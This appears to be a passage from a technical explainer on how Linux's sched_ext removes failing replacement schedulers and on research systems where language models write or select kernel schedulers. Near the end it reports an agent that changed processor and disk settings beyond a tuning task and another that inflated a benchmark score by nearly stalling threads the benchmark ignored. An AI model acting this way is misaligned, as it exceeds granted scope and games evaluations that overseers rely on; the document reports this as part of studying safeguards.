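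Hand-written policies already interfere with each other. According to SIGOPS, one part of Linux merges identical memory pages without considering another part's placement decisions, so the merged page can end up in memory that is slower for the program to access.

Saxena and colleagues leave other problems open too. They want developers to be able to change a guardrail without rebooting the machine. They also suggest replacing some timed checks with checks that run only when the relevant data changes, which would avoid rechecking unchanged values.

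### LDOS since the guardrails paper

The guardrails are part of LDOS (Learning Directed Operating System), a project at four universities funded by the US National Science Foundation. The planned system would train policies away from the machine and install them without a reboot. It would then monitor their decisions and retrain any policy that stopped meeting programs' needs.

There appears to have been little public progress on monitoring. A 2026 SIGOPS article by the LDOS team still lists run-time monitors as something the system needs, and it cites only the May 2025 paper on them. In late 2026, the recent publications on the LDOS website were about testing network protocols and managing memory. No larger evaluation of the guardrails or public release of their code seems to have followed.

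The team has also published work on making policies trustworthy before they run. This work includes Canopy, its successor for microservices, and UNUM, which SIGOPS describes as a system in which several network controllers share one learned representation of the system's state. The aim is to train policies that work well together, which might remove some conflicts that guardrails would otherwise have to settle.

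Several of the guardrail researchers have also begun using language models to write heuristics as ordinary code. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) presented PolicySmith, which searches for a heuristic suited to one setting. *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to heuristics that can be verified. These heuristics run without a neural network, so they avoid LinnOS's delay of several microseconds per read. They can still make bad decisions, and SIGOPS lists preventing catastrophic ones as an open question.

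## How Linux removes a failing scheduler

Linux already ships a watchdog and a fallback for one kind of kernel policy, scheduling, while Saxena and colleagues' guardrails are still a research design. Since version 6.12, released in 2024, Linux has included sched_ext, which lets an administrator replace the scheduler with a BPF program while the machine is running. If the replacement fails, the kernel removes it and returns its tasks to the normal scheduler.

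sched_ext is meant for any replacement scheduler. *Merge tag 'sched_ext-for-6.12'*, the note that accompanied its addition to Linux, lists three goals: easier experiments with scheduling policies, schedulers tailored to one application, and quick scheduler changes on production machines. The kernel applies the same checks whether a person or a language model wrote the replacement.

Those checks only test whether tasks make progress. A replacement scheduler that halves the speed of every program on the machine can therefore stay in use indefinitely, as long as each task gets some processor time now and then.

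### Which tasks the replacement controls

A replacement scheduler puts tasks in queues. According to the kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, each processor runs tasks only from its own local queue. There is also a global queue, and the BPF program can create others. When a task wakes up, the kernel calls one function in the BPF program to suggest a processor and another to put the task in a queue. When a processor's local queue is empty, the kernel checks the global queue. If that is empty too, the kernel calls the BPF program's dispatch function to fetch more work.

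The kernel corrects some of the BPF program's errors immediately. If the program suggests a processor that the task is not allowed to use, the kernel picks a different one, adds one to a counter and lets the program continue scheduling. If the program accepts a task but never sends it to a processor, there is no processor choice to correct, so the kernel needs a watchdog to catch the failure.

By default, the BPF scheduler controls every task with Linux's ordinary, batch or idle scheduling policy, plus any task that selects sched_ext explicitly. It never controls real-time or deadline tasks, which programs use for time-critical work such as audio, or the high-priority kernel threads that move tasks between processors. These all run ahead of the tasks it controls, so its failure does not stop them directly. However, a real-time task can still get stuck if it needs data or a lock from an ordinary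 task that is not running.

A BPF scheduler can also load in a partial mode, where it controls only the tasks that select sched_ext and the normal scheduler keeps the rest. This limits the damage a faulty BPF scheduler can do. However, the normal scheduler's tasks take precedence, so sched_ext tasks may wait longer on a busy machine.

### The stall watchdog

*sched_ext* (Vernet, 2022), the patch that introduced the watchdog, describes leaving ready tasks waiting as the "most common and critical way" for a BPF scheduler to misbehave. The kernel records when each task becomes ready to run. The watchdog regularly checks the tasks that are still waiting, and if any has waited longer than the limit, the kernel removes the scheduler.

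Vernet included an example scheduler, named qmap, that can deliberately leave every nth task waiting. When it did this to `dbus-daemon`, a background program that passes messages between other programs, the kernel log reported:

```
runnable task stall (dbus-daemon[953] failed to run for 6.478s)
```

The limit for qmap was 5 seconds. The watchdog runs at intervals of half the limit, here 2.5 seconds, so it can detect a stall as late as 7.5 seconds after the task became ready:

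longest wait before detection = limit + limit / 2

A BPF scheduler can set its own limit on how long a task may wait, up to 30 seconds, which is also the default. At that setting the watchdog runs every 15 seconds, so a task could wait for 45 seconds before the kernel acts. The Linux 6.16 version of *BPF extensible scheduler class* (Heo and Vernet, 2022), the source file that contains most of sched_ext, keeps the 30-second maximum.

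This limit is far longer than the 100 milliseconds that Saxena and colleagues suggest for starvation. The supervised program also sets the limit itself, so a careless developer or a poor code generator can leave it at 30 seconds. The count restarts each time a task runs, so a scheduler that gave a task a few milliseconds every 29 seconds would never trip the watchdog, even though the task would run too slowly to be useful.

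The watchdog can also remove a BPF scheduler that is working correctly, because it measures how long a task has waited, whatever the reason. For example, a real-time task that never gives up its processor can delay an ordinary task for too long. Newer kernels reserve some processor time for sched_ext tasks, which should make this less likely.

### Checking that the watchdog still runs

The watchdog runs in a kernel background thread, and the BPF scheduler decides when most such threads run. A scheduler that starved every task could therefore starve the watchdog too. Vernet's example scheduler has a separate option for stalling kernel threads, which lets developers test this case.

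The kernel handles the problem with a second, much simpler check. A hardware timer interrupts each processor many times a second, whether or not the BPF scheduler is working. On each tick, the kernel compares the current time with the time of the watchdog's last scan and removes the scheduler if the gap exceeds the limit. In Vernet's log of this case, the watchdog "failed to check in for 5.001s", just over the 5-second limit. This check responds faster than a scan of the waiting tasks because it runs on every tick.

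Vernet reported no measurements of the overhead but expected it to be negligible, because the watchdog runs infrequently and scans only waiting tasks.

### Errors, lockups and the SysRq-S key

The kernel also removes a scheduler that makes an error, such as passing an invalid argument to certain kernel functions. A BPF scheduler can report an error itself if its developer has included a check for it.

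Three older parts of Linux detect processors that have stopped working normally. They existed before sched_ext, and each now tries removing the BPF scheduler:

- **RCU stall detector.** The kernel often has to wait until every processor has finished with some old data before freeing it. A stall means that a processor has held up this process for too long.
- **Soft-lockup detector.** A processor is stuck in kernel code and no other task gets a turn on it, but it still responds to interrupts.
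- **Hard-lockup detector.** The processor no longer responds to ordinary interrupts either.

The BPF scheduler may not have caused any of these problems. Heo and Vernet acknowledge this in their comments on the code for RCU stalls, but the kernel removes the scheduler anyway in the hope of avoiding a crash. Losing the custom scheduler unnecessarily is less harmful than a missed failure that could bring down everything running on the machine. The comments on the soft-lockup code describe a known case on machines with two large Intel processors, where a BPF scheduler could jam the system by making many cores use the same queue.

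A person can trigger the fallback by pressing SysRq-S, a key combination that the kernel handles itself. SysRq-D records debugging information and leaves the scheduler running. Stopping the ordinary program that loaded the BPF scheduler also removes the scheduler. Manual removal is the only part of sched_ext that can take scheduling quality into account, because an administrator can notice that the machine has become slow even though every task is making progress.

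### From the BPF scheduler to the normal one

Returning the tasks to the normal scheduler requires locks, and a task that the failed scheduler isn't running may hold one of them. If the kernel waited for that lock, it would wait forever. In the mailing-list discussion of machine learning in Linux, Kara warned about the same kind of circular wait involving file systems.

The kernel avoids the trap by first switching to a crude scheduler of its own, called bypass mode, which it can start without taking any lock that a waiting task might hold. The whole removal goes like this:

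1. The first trigger claims the removal, so that a second error cannot start another one. The kernel also sets an "aborting" flag.
2. A helper thread turns on bypass mode. The kernel takes every waiting task out of its queue and puts it back under the new rules.
3. Now that every task can make progress, including any that hold locks, the kernel takes the locks it needs. It then moves each task back to the scheduler that its policy calls for, usually the normal one.
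4. The kernel waits for any BPF scheduler functions that are still running to finish. It writes the reason for the removal to the log and calls the BPF program's exit function.
5. Bypass mode ends.

In bypass mode, the kernel ignores the BPF program's functions for choosing a processor, queuing tasks and fetching more work. It runs tasks in the order they joined the queue, for 5 milliseconds at a time by default, and gives urgent programs no priority over background jobs. This would work poorly over a long period, but bypass mode only has to keep tasks running until the normal scheduler takes over.

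Linux therefore has two fallbacks, one that is simple enough to start in a badly damaged system and one that performs well.

The kernel also uses bypass mode when it loads a BPF scheduler or unloads one normally, so the code runs regularly, though mostly on healthy machines. Administrators can read counters that show how many times bypass mode has started and how many nanoseconds the system has spent in it. Another counter shows whether anyone has loaded a BPF scheduler since boot. After a removal, Linux uses its normal scheduler until a program loads a BPF scheduler again.

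Switching schedulers could affect tasks that the BPF scheduler had never controlled. Until a late fix for Linux 6.19, loading and removing a BPF scheduler could leave the kernel threads that move tasks between processors with too low a priority. Heo (2025) called the bug subtle in *sched_ext*, the request to merge the changes for that version.

### When bypass mode could not start

After a scheduler fails, bypass mode may have to start on a machine with thousands of tasks in the wrong queues.

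The first version of bypass mode put all tasks in a single queue. A processor must lock a queue before taking a task from it, and on machines with several processor sockets, competition for that lock could cause a live-lock, in which every processor is busy but no task makes progress. *History log of /linux/kernel/sched/ext.c* shows that Linus Torvalds merged a fix in September 2024, before the first release with sched_ext. The developers gave each NUMA node, a group of processors that share nearby memory, its own queue. They also added a "breather", which inserted short delays while bypass mode started so that fewer processors would compete for a lock at once.

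This worked well for most machines. Then Dan Schatzberg found another way to cause a live-lock, which Heo (2025) describes in detail in *sched_ext*, the introduction to a set of 14 patches. Programs can pin a task to certain processors so that it cannot run on any others. If a queue contains many tasks pinned to other processors, a processor may have to look through many tasks before it finds one it can run. It holds the lock while it looks, and the other processors wait.

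Suppose 20,000 tasks share one queue and belong to 20 equal groups, each pinned to a separate set of processors. Any given processor can run only 1,000 of the tasks, so in the worst case it would examine 19,000 others before finding one it could run. On a large server, a hundred or more processors could be searching the queue at once. Competition for the queue could be so severe that bypass mode never finished starting, which left the kernel unable to remove the scheduler even though the watchdog had worked.

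### The repair in Linux 6.19

Heo first gave each processor its own bypass queue, which largely removed the competition for shared locks. But a processor could already be in the middle of a long search when the removal began, and the breather slowed such searches without ending them. Heo replaced the breather with the "aborting" flag. A processor that finds the flag set during one of these searches gives up immediately. This would be wrong in normal operation because it might leave work undone, but during a removal the kernel is about to put all the tasks in new queues anyway.

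Separate queues created a problem if the failed scheduler had sent nearly all the tasks to one processor, because they would all end up in that processor's bypass queue. With 20,000 tasks at 5 milliseconds each, the last would wait 100 seconds for its first turn. Heo therefore added a load balancer, which by default runs every half second during bypass mode and moves tasks from long queues to short ones within the same NUMA node. If that node had 96 processors and the tasks could run on any of them, each processor would receive about 208 tasks and give them all a first turn in just over a second. Heo also shortened each task's turn in bypass mode.

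The load balancer's only purpose is to keep every task moving at a reasonable pace, so it balances queues only roughly. It leaves a queue alone unless the queue is much longer than average and would take a significant time to clear.

The last part of the repair covered cases where the shared queue locked up processors before any other check detected a problem. Heo (2025), in another *sched_ext* patch, connected sched_ext to the hard-lockup detector. When the detector finds a locked processor, it now calls a sched_ext handler before doing anything else. If the handler starts removing a BPF scheduler, the detector waits until its next check. If the processor is still locked then, the detector responds as usual. Heo considered the delay acceptable because the only other remedy for a hard lockup was to crash the machine.

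Heo tested the patches on a server with two AMD EPYC processors (192 logical processors in total) and about 20,000 tasks ready to run. One test reproduced Schatzberg's problem with 20 groups of pinned tasks and a simple scheduler that put all the tasks in one queue. The system could "reliably survive" and remove the scheduler.

For the other test, Heo wrote scx_cpu0, a scheduler that sends every task to the first processor. Without the patches, removing it caused RCU stalls and left tasks hanging, but with them removal took about a second.

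These tests are more informative than unloading a scheduler from an idle machine, because the fallback had to start in conditions in which it had previously failed. But Heo reported results for only one machine and did not say how many runs there were, and each scheduler failed in the way that the repair being tested addressed. *Merge tag 'sched_ext-for-6.19'* confirms that the work went into Linux 6.19.

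### A lockup handler that could lock up

The new hard-lockup handler soon had problems too. A processor in a hard lockup no longer accepts ordinary interrupts, so Linux can detect the lockup with a non-maskable interrupt (NMI), which the processor cannot ignore. Code that runs in an NMI can interrupt anything, including code that holds a lock. If the NMI code then waits for that lock, it will wait forever, because the interrupted code can't release the lock until the NMI code finishes.

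In Linux 7.1, developers began to support several BPF schedulers on one machine, some nested under others. *Linux kernel mirror (for testing)* describes this as a substantial restructuring of parts of sched_ext, including bypass mode and the watchdog. Removing a scheduler now also meant removing all those nested under it, and the kernel took a lock while it went through them. The hard-lockup handler, which is meant to rescue a locked machine, ran this code from an NMI and could therefore deadlock the machine.

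A patch of 24 April moved the work out of the NMI (Heo, 2026, *sched_ext*). After the change, the handler only recorded which processor was locked and scheduled the removal to run at the next ordinary interrupt. Heo confirmed later that day that the fix would go into 7.1, so the deadlock should not have reached a finished release (Heo, 2026, *Re*).

But the fix failed when the detector ran on the processor that had locked up. That processor no longer accepted ordinary interrupts, so the scheduled work never ran and the BPF scheduler stayed in place.

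The April patch had also changed what the handler returned to the detector. The original handler returned "true" only when it had started a removal, which could happen only once. The new one returned "true" whenever a BPF scheduler was loaded, and each "true" made the detector skip the lockup report it would otherwise have made. Together, the two defects could leave a processor locked up without the kernel removing the scheduler, logging a warning or taking the detector's usual emergency measures, however many times the detector ran.

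### The July patches

Heo fixed both defects in July. In *sched_ext*, the introduction to a set of five patches, Heo (2026) explains that it had been unsafe to start the removal path from any NMI, and that the hard-lockup handler was just one way to do so. Administrators can also trace the kernel by attaching small BPF programs to its functions, some of which run in NMIs. If a BPF program running in an NMI called a sched_ext function with a bad argument, the resulting error report could deadlock the machine.

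To solve this, the kernel now does the urgent part of the removal separately. It needs no lock to set the "aborting" flag on the scheduler and all those nested under it, so it can do this immediately, even in an NMI. It postpones the steps that need a lock until ordinary interrupts work again.

If a processor locks up while searching a queue, the NMI handler sets the flag and returns. The processor resumes its search, detects that the flag is set and stops searching. It can then accept ordinary interrupts again, and the rest of the removal can run. This works only if the BPF scheduler caused the lockup in code that checks the flag. A processor that has locked up for an unrelated reason, such as a faulty driver, will stay locked.

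Heo (2026) changed the *sched_ext* handler to start the removal directly from the NMI. The patch also corrected what the handler returns to the detector, which is again "true" only if that call started the removal. If the processor is still locked at the next check, the kernel reports the lockup normally. Heo's messages explain the reasoning carefully but mention no test in which a processor locked itself up.

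Linux adopted these changes. In *Re*, a message of 27 July, Heo (2026) accepted all five patches into the branch for version 7.3. Torvalds merged that branch on 20 August, according to *History log of /linux/kernel/sched/ext/sub.c*, and the merge note mentions the direct recovery from hard lockups. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) gives the release date as 18 October in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*.

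Older versions of Linux may still have the flawed handler. Heo's April patch originally included a request to copy it to stable kernels, the maintained versions of earlier releases, but the July patch for the handler did not. In September 2026, the sched_ext source in one stable branch still contained the April code.

### Other defects in the removal path

In a February 2026 mailing-list thread about *sched_ext*, developers discussed another way for a removal to stop halfway. The kernel first claims the removal and then wakes the helper thread that carries it out. Between those two steps, the kernel could interrupt the task performing them to run a different one. The BPF scheduler then decided when the interrupted task would resume. If it never resumed that task, the helper thread would not wake, bypass mode would not start, and no later error could trigger a removal because one had already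 been claimed. The fix prevents the kernel from switching tasks between the two steps.

The patch attributed this defect to the repair work for Linux 6.19. One reviewer thought it had probably existed since the first version of sched_ext, which would mean nobody had noticed it for several releases. The defect matters only when the timing is very unlucky, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to find it.

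Another defect came from an attempt to make removal safer. Cheng (2026), in *sched_ext*, traced a kernel crash to an earlier change that sent every removal through an extra deferred step. The code that unloaded a BPF scheduler was supposed to wait for the removal to finish before freeing the scheduler's memory. After the change, it could check for unfinished work before the deferred step had created any, and so free the memory too early. The kernel then tried to call a function in the scheduler that no longer existed, so even a deliberate unloading could crash the machine.

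During work on Linux 7.3, Heo also found that the stall watchdog could miss a task that never ran. If a BPF scheduler sent a task to a processor that the scheduler had no permission to use, the kernel rejected the task and handed it back. A faulty scheduler could then send it to the same processor again. The code that returned rejected tasks had priority over the timer interrupt, so an endless loop of rejections blocked everything else on that processor, including the stall detection that developers had assumed would eventually catch the task. The kernel now counts how many times a task has gone back to its scheduler without running, and removes the scheduler if the count goes too high.

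### Falling back to another replacement

Linux 7.3 also completed support for nested schedulers, which changes where some tasks go after a failure. The main BPF scheduler can hand a group of tasks to a sub-scheduler, another BPF program, and let it use certain processors. If the sub-scheduler fails, the kernel puts its tasks in bypass mode and then transfers them to the scheduler above it, which keeps running normally.

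When the kernel removes a failing sub-scheduler, it moves the tasks to the scheduler above, which keeps the fault from disrupting the whole machine. However, that scheduler is also a replacement for the normal one and may not have been verified. If it cannot accept one of the tasks, the kernel removes it too. When the kernel removes the main BPF scheduler, the tasks return to the normal scheduler.

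When a machine runs several schedulers, the kernel also has to work out which one is at fault. A task may be pinned to a processor that its scheduler isn't allowed to use. Previously, such a task waited until the watchdog removed the whole scheduler. In Linux 7.3, a scheduler can mark the task for "rescue", and the kernel then runs it directly. The task runs slowly, but the scheduler stays in place. The rescue budget defaults to 2% of each processor's time, so it takes 250 milliseconds to build up one 5-millisecond turn. Waiting tasks share this budget.

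A sub-scheduler that marks too many tasks could use up this budget and leave another sub-scheduler's task waiting. The stall watchdog would then remove the scheduler that owned the waiting task, even though the other had caused the delay. The kernel therefore keeps a running average of how much rescue time each sub-scheduler uses on each processor. If a task waits too long for rescue (more than 4 seconds by default), the kernel removes the sub-scheduler that has recently used the most rescue time on that processor. This works only if the watchdog's limit is longer than the rescue limit, so the kernel logs a warning when a BPF scheduler sets a watchdog limit that is too short.

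## Schedulers written or chosen by language models

A scheduler makes a decision every few microseconds, but even a small language model takes milliseconds to answer. In *AKTS*, Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh (2026) measured 13.5 milliseconds for a very small model, during which a busy kernel could make more than a thousand scheduling decisions. Researchers have therefore avoided using language models for individual decisions. In some designs the model writes a scheduler in advance, and in others it chooses among existing schedulers or settings.

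sched_ext makes both approaches practical. According to *Extensible Scheduler Class*, "system integrity is maintained no matter what the BPF scheduler does". That covers whether the machine keeps running, and the designs differ in how much they check whether its applications run well.

### An unaided coding agent

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic OS*, first tested what a coding agent could do alone. They gave Anthropic's Claude Code an empty folder, full permissions and an instruction to write a BPF program for a first-in, first-out scheduler, which runs tasks in the order they become ready. They estimated that an expert could do this in about five minutes.

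One of three attempts produced a working scheduler. That attempt took 33 minutes, 221 calls to the model and about $6, and the scheduler was slower than the Linux default on some workloads. Another attempt ended after 6 minutes with pseudo-code, which a computer cannot run. The third produced a program that recorded scheduling events instead of making scheduling decisions.

The agent had root access, or unrestricted control of the machine, so it could have crashed the system during testing, and it had no fallback of its own. sched_ext would still have removed a stalled scheduler, but it could not have undone the agent's other commands. Agents' commands can go well beyond their task. In *TuxBot*, Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues (2026) asked an agent with a command line to tune a database server, and it switched processors off and changed the disk scheduler.

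Coding agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so the success rate and the cost are out of date, but giving an agent root access is still risky.

### SchedCP: staged tests and a circuit breaker

Zheng and colleagues then built SchedCP, a set of tools that stands between the agent and the kernel. The agent can request measurements of a workload, search a library of existing schedulers, and submit new code or settings. SchedCP checks each submission in stages:

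1. The kernel's BPF verifier checks that the code is safe to run.
2. A second analyser looks for scheduling faults that the verifier ignores, such as starvation and unfairness.
3. The scheduler runs in a small virtual machine, where SchedCP tests its correctness and speed.
4. If it passes, SchedCP issues a signed token that permits a canary deployment, a closely monitored trial on live work. A circuit breaker restores the last scheduler known to work well if performance drops.

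The circuit breaker responds to poor performance, which the kernel's stall watchdog does not measure. But Zheng and colleagues do not say how large a drop in performance trips it, and they report no test in which it tripped. The breaker may also restore a scheduler that a model wrote rather than a conventional one.

The public software may lag behind this design. The project's page, eunomia-bpf's *SchedCP*, describes it as experimental. The tools listed there can create, verify, start and stop a scheduler, but none handles canary deployment or automatic return. Zheng and colleagues designed SchedCP so that the agent would not need root access, but the page tells users to put their administrator password in an environment variable. Programs normally inherit such variables from the program that starts them, so an agent might be able to read the password.

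In the performance tests, the agent did best by choosing among schedulers that people had written. Compiling the Linux kernel took 13.57 seconds with the default scheduler and 8.31 seconds with the agent's first choice. After three rounds of adjustment, the build ran 1.79 times as fast as with the default.

On a different benchmark, the agent's first choice cut throughput from 910 to 741 requests per second and raised the 99th-percentile delay from 40.3 to 46.1 milliseconds. Three rounds later, the agent had found a scheduler that handled 1,452 requests per second. On a live system, only the circuit breaker could have caught the first choice.

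The agent also wrote new schedulers for eight batch workloads, each with 39 short tasks and one long one. It recognised the pattern and had the schedulers start the long task first, which cut total time by 20% on average. With SchedCP's tools, the cost of generating a scheduler fell to about $0.50 and the time to 2.5 minutes.

### AKTS: the model can only write a number

In Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh's AKTS, the model chooses among existing scheduling policies instead of generating code on the running system. The verifier checks a small library of policies once, before the scheduler starts, and each policy occupies a numbered slot. Whenever the kernel calls the scheduler, a short piece of code called the dispatcher reads a number from memory and jumps to the policy in that slot. The model reads measurements of the machine about every 100 milliseconds and can only change that number.

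Changing it took 920 nanoseconds at the median and 950 at the 99th percentile, about as fast as changing an ordinary kernel setting. Writing, compiling and verifying new code takes seconds to minutes. These figures exclude the 13.5 milliseconds the model takes to choose a policy, which account for nearly all of the delay.

In 16 of 48 trials, the model's answer was not a valid slot number. Several times it answered "3" when the choices were 0 and 1, and once it answered "0.3". To test the effect of such a mistake, Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh pointed the dispatcher at an empty slot. All 60,217 calls went to Linux's default method of choosing a processor, every test program finished, and the kernel logged no crash. The AKTS scheduler stayed loaded throughout, so this fallback bypasses the missing policy without removing the AI component. The model's choice takes effect again as soon as it writes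 a valid number.

This protection works only if the wrong number points to an empty slot. If the library had held four policies, "3" would have selected one of them.

Valid but poor choices were the harder problem. With a better prompt, three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters always gave a valid number, but each gave the same number whether the machine was busy or quiet. Each was right in 20 of 40 trials, no better than chance. Restricting the output to 0 and 1 did not change the results. A larger model would probably choose better, but it would also take longer.

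Another experiment shows what a poor choice costs. A server that answered requests with a language model shared four processor cores with eight programs doing background work. One policy favoured the requests and the other favoured the background work:

| Result | Request policy | Background policy | Switching between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the start of an answer in a burst | 225.8 ms | 358.0 ms | 229.0 ms |
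| Requests served in a burst | 1,132 | 738 | 1,129 |
| Background work, compared with the background policy | 91% | 100% | 97% |

If a model kept choosing the background policy, users would wait 59% longer during every burst. The number it returned would still be valid, the policy would have passed the verifier, and tasks might not stall.

Switching gave nearly the best of both policies, but Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh told the system when each burst began instead of having a model choose, so the last column is an upper limit on what a model could achieve. They designed, but did not build, a guard inside the kernel that could reset a bad choice without waiting for the model. They also do not describe an expiry time for the number, like the one SOL attaches to every prediction, so if the model hung, its last choice would stay in force.

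TuxBot applies a similar restriction to ordinary Linux settings. Its model proposes values for up to 41 of them, and a validator rejects any outside the permitted ranges. If the kernel rejects a change, the previous configuration stays in place, and TuxBot restores the original settings when the session ends. Even with these safeguards, Liargkovas and colleagues found that performance was worse than under the default settings in about 17% of the five-second intervals during tuning, compared with about 29% for the best conventional tuner they tried. Both figures exclude two workloads on which the conventional tuners performed catastrophically.

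### How MorphSched generates a scheduler

MorphSched has a model write a complete scheduler for one combination of machine, main application and background work. It first measures the application under the default scheduler and sets a target relative to that result, because a fixed target might be impossible to reach on a slow machine.

The model then writes a structured plan that sets out which tasks to favour, which queues they join and what protects the other tasks. Next it defines the data that the scheduler's BPF program, which runs in the kernel, will exchange with the scheduler's other part, an ordinary program that loads and controls it. MorphSched freezes the definition, and the model writes the two programs separately to fit it. A fixed template supplies the rest, so the model writes only four files. MorphSched compiles the result, submits it to the BPF verifier, loads it and runs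 the real workload.

A model told only to speed up one application might do so by starving everything else. *MorphSched* therefore sets a minimum for the background work too:

background shortfall = (required share × normal throughput − measured throughput) / normal throughput

MorphSched accepts a scheduler only if the main application has met its target and the shortfall is zero. A negative shortfall counts as zero. In one test, Redis, a program that stores data in memory, shared a machine with a stress program. The stress program completed 40,743 operations per second under the default scheduler and had to keep at least 85% of that, or 34,632. Under the generated scheduler it kept 89.2%, about 36,300, so the shortfall was zero. Redis's 99th-percentile delay fell from 14.1 to 10.9 milliseconds. If the stress program had kept only 70%, the shortfall would have been 0.15 and MorphSched would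 have rejected the scheduler regardless of Redis's speed.

The formula uses the stress program's total output, so it does not test every task. One worker could stall while the others made up for its lost output. The generated Redis scheduler puts all unrelated tasks in a queue designed to avoid starvation, but the acceptance test does not measure those tasks. If one of them never ran, the kernel's watchdog would have to detect the failure.

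The automatic measurement of background progress in *MorphSched*'s code repository works only when the background program is a processor stress test. For the other four kinds of background work, such as file compression, the repository keeps raw logs and describes the measurement as unfinished. MorphSched's developers tested 120 configurations, 80 of which used those four kinds. If the developers used this code in their tests, no automatic check stopped a scheduler from winning in those 80 configurations by slowing the background program.

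### Repair, rejection and results

MorphSched handles broken schedulers differently from slow ones. If the code fails during compilation, verification or execution, MorphSched keeps the plan and asks the model to repair the code. Repeated repairs tend to add redundant checks, which slow down code that runs at every scheduling decision. When a series of repairs keeps producing errors, MorphSched returns to an earlier version and gives the model a summary of the failed attempts to prompt a different approach.

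If the scheduler runs properly but misses its target, MorphSched changes the plan, sometimes by combining parts of earlier plans. In a selection of cases, 12 of 69 attempts ended in errors, 33 missed the target and 24 succeeded. If an attempt fails during the search, the system falls back to the default scheduler.

MorphSched's accepted schedulers beat the default in all 120 configurations, by 26.5% on average and by 87.3% at most. The measure was 99th-percentile delay for three server programs and throughput for the Sysbench processor benchmark. Average delay, however, got worse in 9 of the 90 server configurations, by up to 8.7%. MorphSched tuned and tested each scheduler on the same workload, so the results do not show how a scheduler would perform if the workload changed.

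MorphSched's developers compared it in some tests with five schedulers that people had written for sched_ext. Two of the five did better than MorphSched when Redis ran alongside the processor stress test. On Sysbench, all five were slower than the Linux default. With a kernel build running in the background, for example, they scored between 1,802 and 2,218, compared with 3,357 for the default and 3,706 for MorphSched. The kernel evidently did not stop any of the five before the benchmark ended.

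MorphSched does not describe a monitor of its own for a scheduler already in use. It recommends stronger static analysis, longer stress tests and guardrails before anyone uses a generated scheduler in production.

### pMVX: trying policies on copies

A live machine shows how an application performs under its current scheduler, but not how it would have performed under another at the same moment. *pMVX* (Singh, Federmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compares schedulers by running several isolated copies of the operating system, each with a different scheduler but the same virtual hardware and work. After repeated trials, it records which scheduler did best for each pattern of processor, memory, disk and network activity.

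On the production machine, pMVX measures the current pattern, finds the most similar recorded pattern and loads the scheduler that suited it. Singh and colleagues present this as a service for AI agents that manage computers, although the lookup does not need a language model. Performance improved by 20–30% on scheduling-sensitive workloads, such as programs that exchange many messages, and matched the default on others. They call these results preliminary and give no breakdown.

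Each candidate scheduler needs roughly one extra system, so comparing five at once takes five copies of the operating system and the application, each with its own processor time and memory. Singh and colleagues publish no figures for this overhead, and they list the balance between resource use and realism as an open problem.

Some things are hard to copy no matter how much is spent. A copy of an online shop must not charge customers again, so a stand-in has to replace the payment service, and it may respond faster or slower than the real one. If customers wait for one page before requesting the next, a faster scheduler would have led them to send requests that are not in the recording. Copies on the same physical server also compete with one another for its caches and memory.

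The lookup can also go wrong. It always finds a nearest match, even for an out-of-distribution input, and Singh and colleagues mention no minimum similarity. To avoid switching rapidly between schedulers, pMVX keeps each one for a minimum time, which prolongs a bad choice.

### What is left to the kernel

All four designs rely on the kernel to remove a scheduler that stalls a task or locks up a processor. They differ in what happens if a scheduler in use is merely slow:

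| Design | Response to a slow scheduler in use |
|---|---|
| SchedCP | A circuit breaker restores an earlier scheduler, with no reported test |
| AKTS | None until the model writes a better number |
| MorphSched | None described |
| pMVX | None described, though a change in the workload may prompt a switch |

Removal by the kernel is also imprecise for AKTS, because all of its policies belong to one loaded scheduler. If a single policy stalls a task, the kernel removes the whole library, including the policies that work. After that, the model's number has no effect.

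### Slow without a stall

Sysman and colleagues measured a slowdown that the stall watchdog is not designed to detect. They ran a database on 11 processor threads at a fixed request rate, alongside 11 batch tasks that never stopped computing. With the default scheduler, the database's 99th-percentile response time was 17.9 milliseconds. It rose to 4.4 seconds with a sched_ext scheduler that gave every task a 20-millisecond turn and never let a newly woken task overtake one that was already waiting. The same scheduler nearly doubled batch throughput on a different workload, so it was not faulty in general.

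Short waits can add up to seconds, as an example with invented figures shows. A database process receives five transactions a second, each with 20 steps, and sleeps after each step until the next instruction arrives. A step takes 1 millisecond, so a transaction normally takes 20 milliseconds, and the process is idle most of the time.

Under the new scheduler, the process waits 19 milliseconds behind batch tasks before every step:

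time per transaction = 20 steps × (19 + 1) milliseconds = 400 milliseconds

The process can now finish only 2.5 transactions a second while five arrive. After ten seconds, 50 have arrived and 25 are waiting. Each takes 0.4 seconds, so the next customer must wait ten seconds before the process starts on their request.

The delay builds up in a queue of transactions, but the kernel measures only how long tasks wait. It never finds a task that has waited more than 19 milliseconds, so the watchdog would not catch the problem with its default limit of 30 seconds, or even with the 100-millisecond limit that Saxena and colleagues suggest.

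Detecting this requires a measurement of the application, such as its response time, but Sysman and colleagues note that applications often do not report one. Their system, Polymorph, uses processor counters to guess what kind of work is running. An AI agent wrote its scheduler and a small tuning program in advance, and no model runs afterwards. Every two seconds, the tuning program chooses one of three settings. If the processors are almost fully busy and tasks run only briefly each time they wake, it chooses the setting that lets newly woken tasks move ahead in the queue. With that setting fixed, the database's 99th-percentile response time was 4.3 milliseconds.

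When settings are invalid, Polymorph falls back to a single queue with turns of 20 milliseconds, which is also sched_ext's default policy. This fallback is less reassuring because, on the same mixture of database and batch work, that policy had a response time of 10.2 seconds, the worst of the five schedulers tested.

A performance measurement can miss harm too, if it covers only part of the work. Sysman and colleagues also had a separate agent write a scheduler and score each attempt on a set of benchmarks. The agent raised the score on one benchmark by nearly stopping a group of threads whose work that benchmark did not count.

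Restoring the default scheduler prevents new harm but doesn't clear the existing queue. In the invented example, the process could again complete 50 transactions a second while five arrived, so it would clear the 25 waiting ones in about 0.6 seconds. A busier server has less spare capacity. Liargkovas and colleagues found that bad settings from conventional tuners could create a backlog from which a search engine did not recover for the rest of the session. In such a case, the fallback might also have to discard some waiting requests.

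## A proposed Linux machine-learning library with four modes

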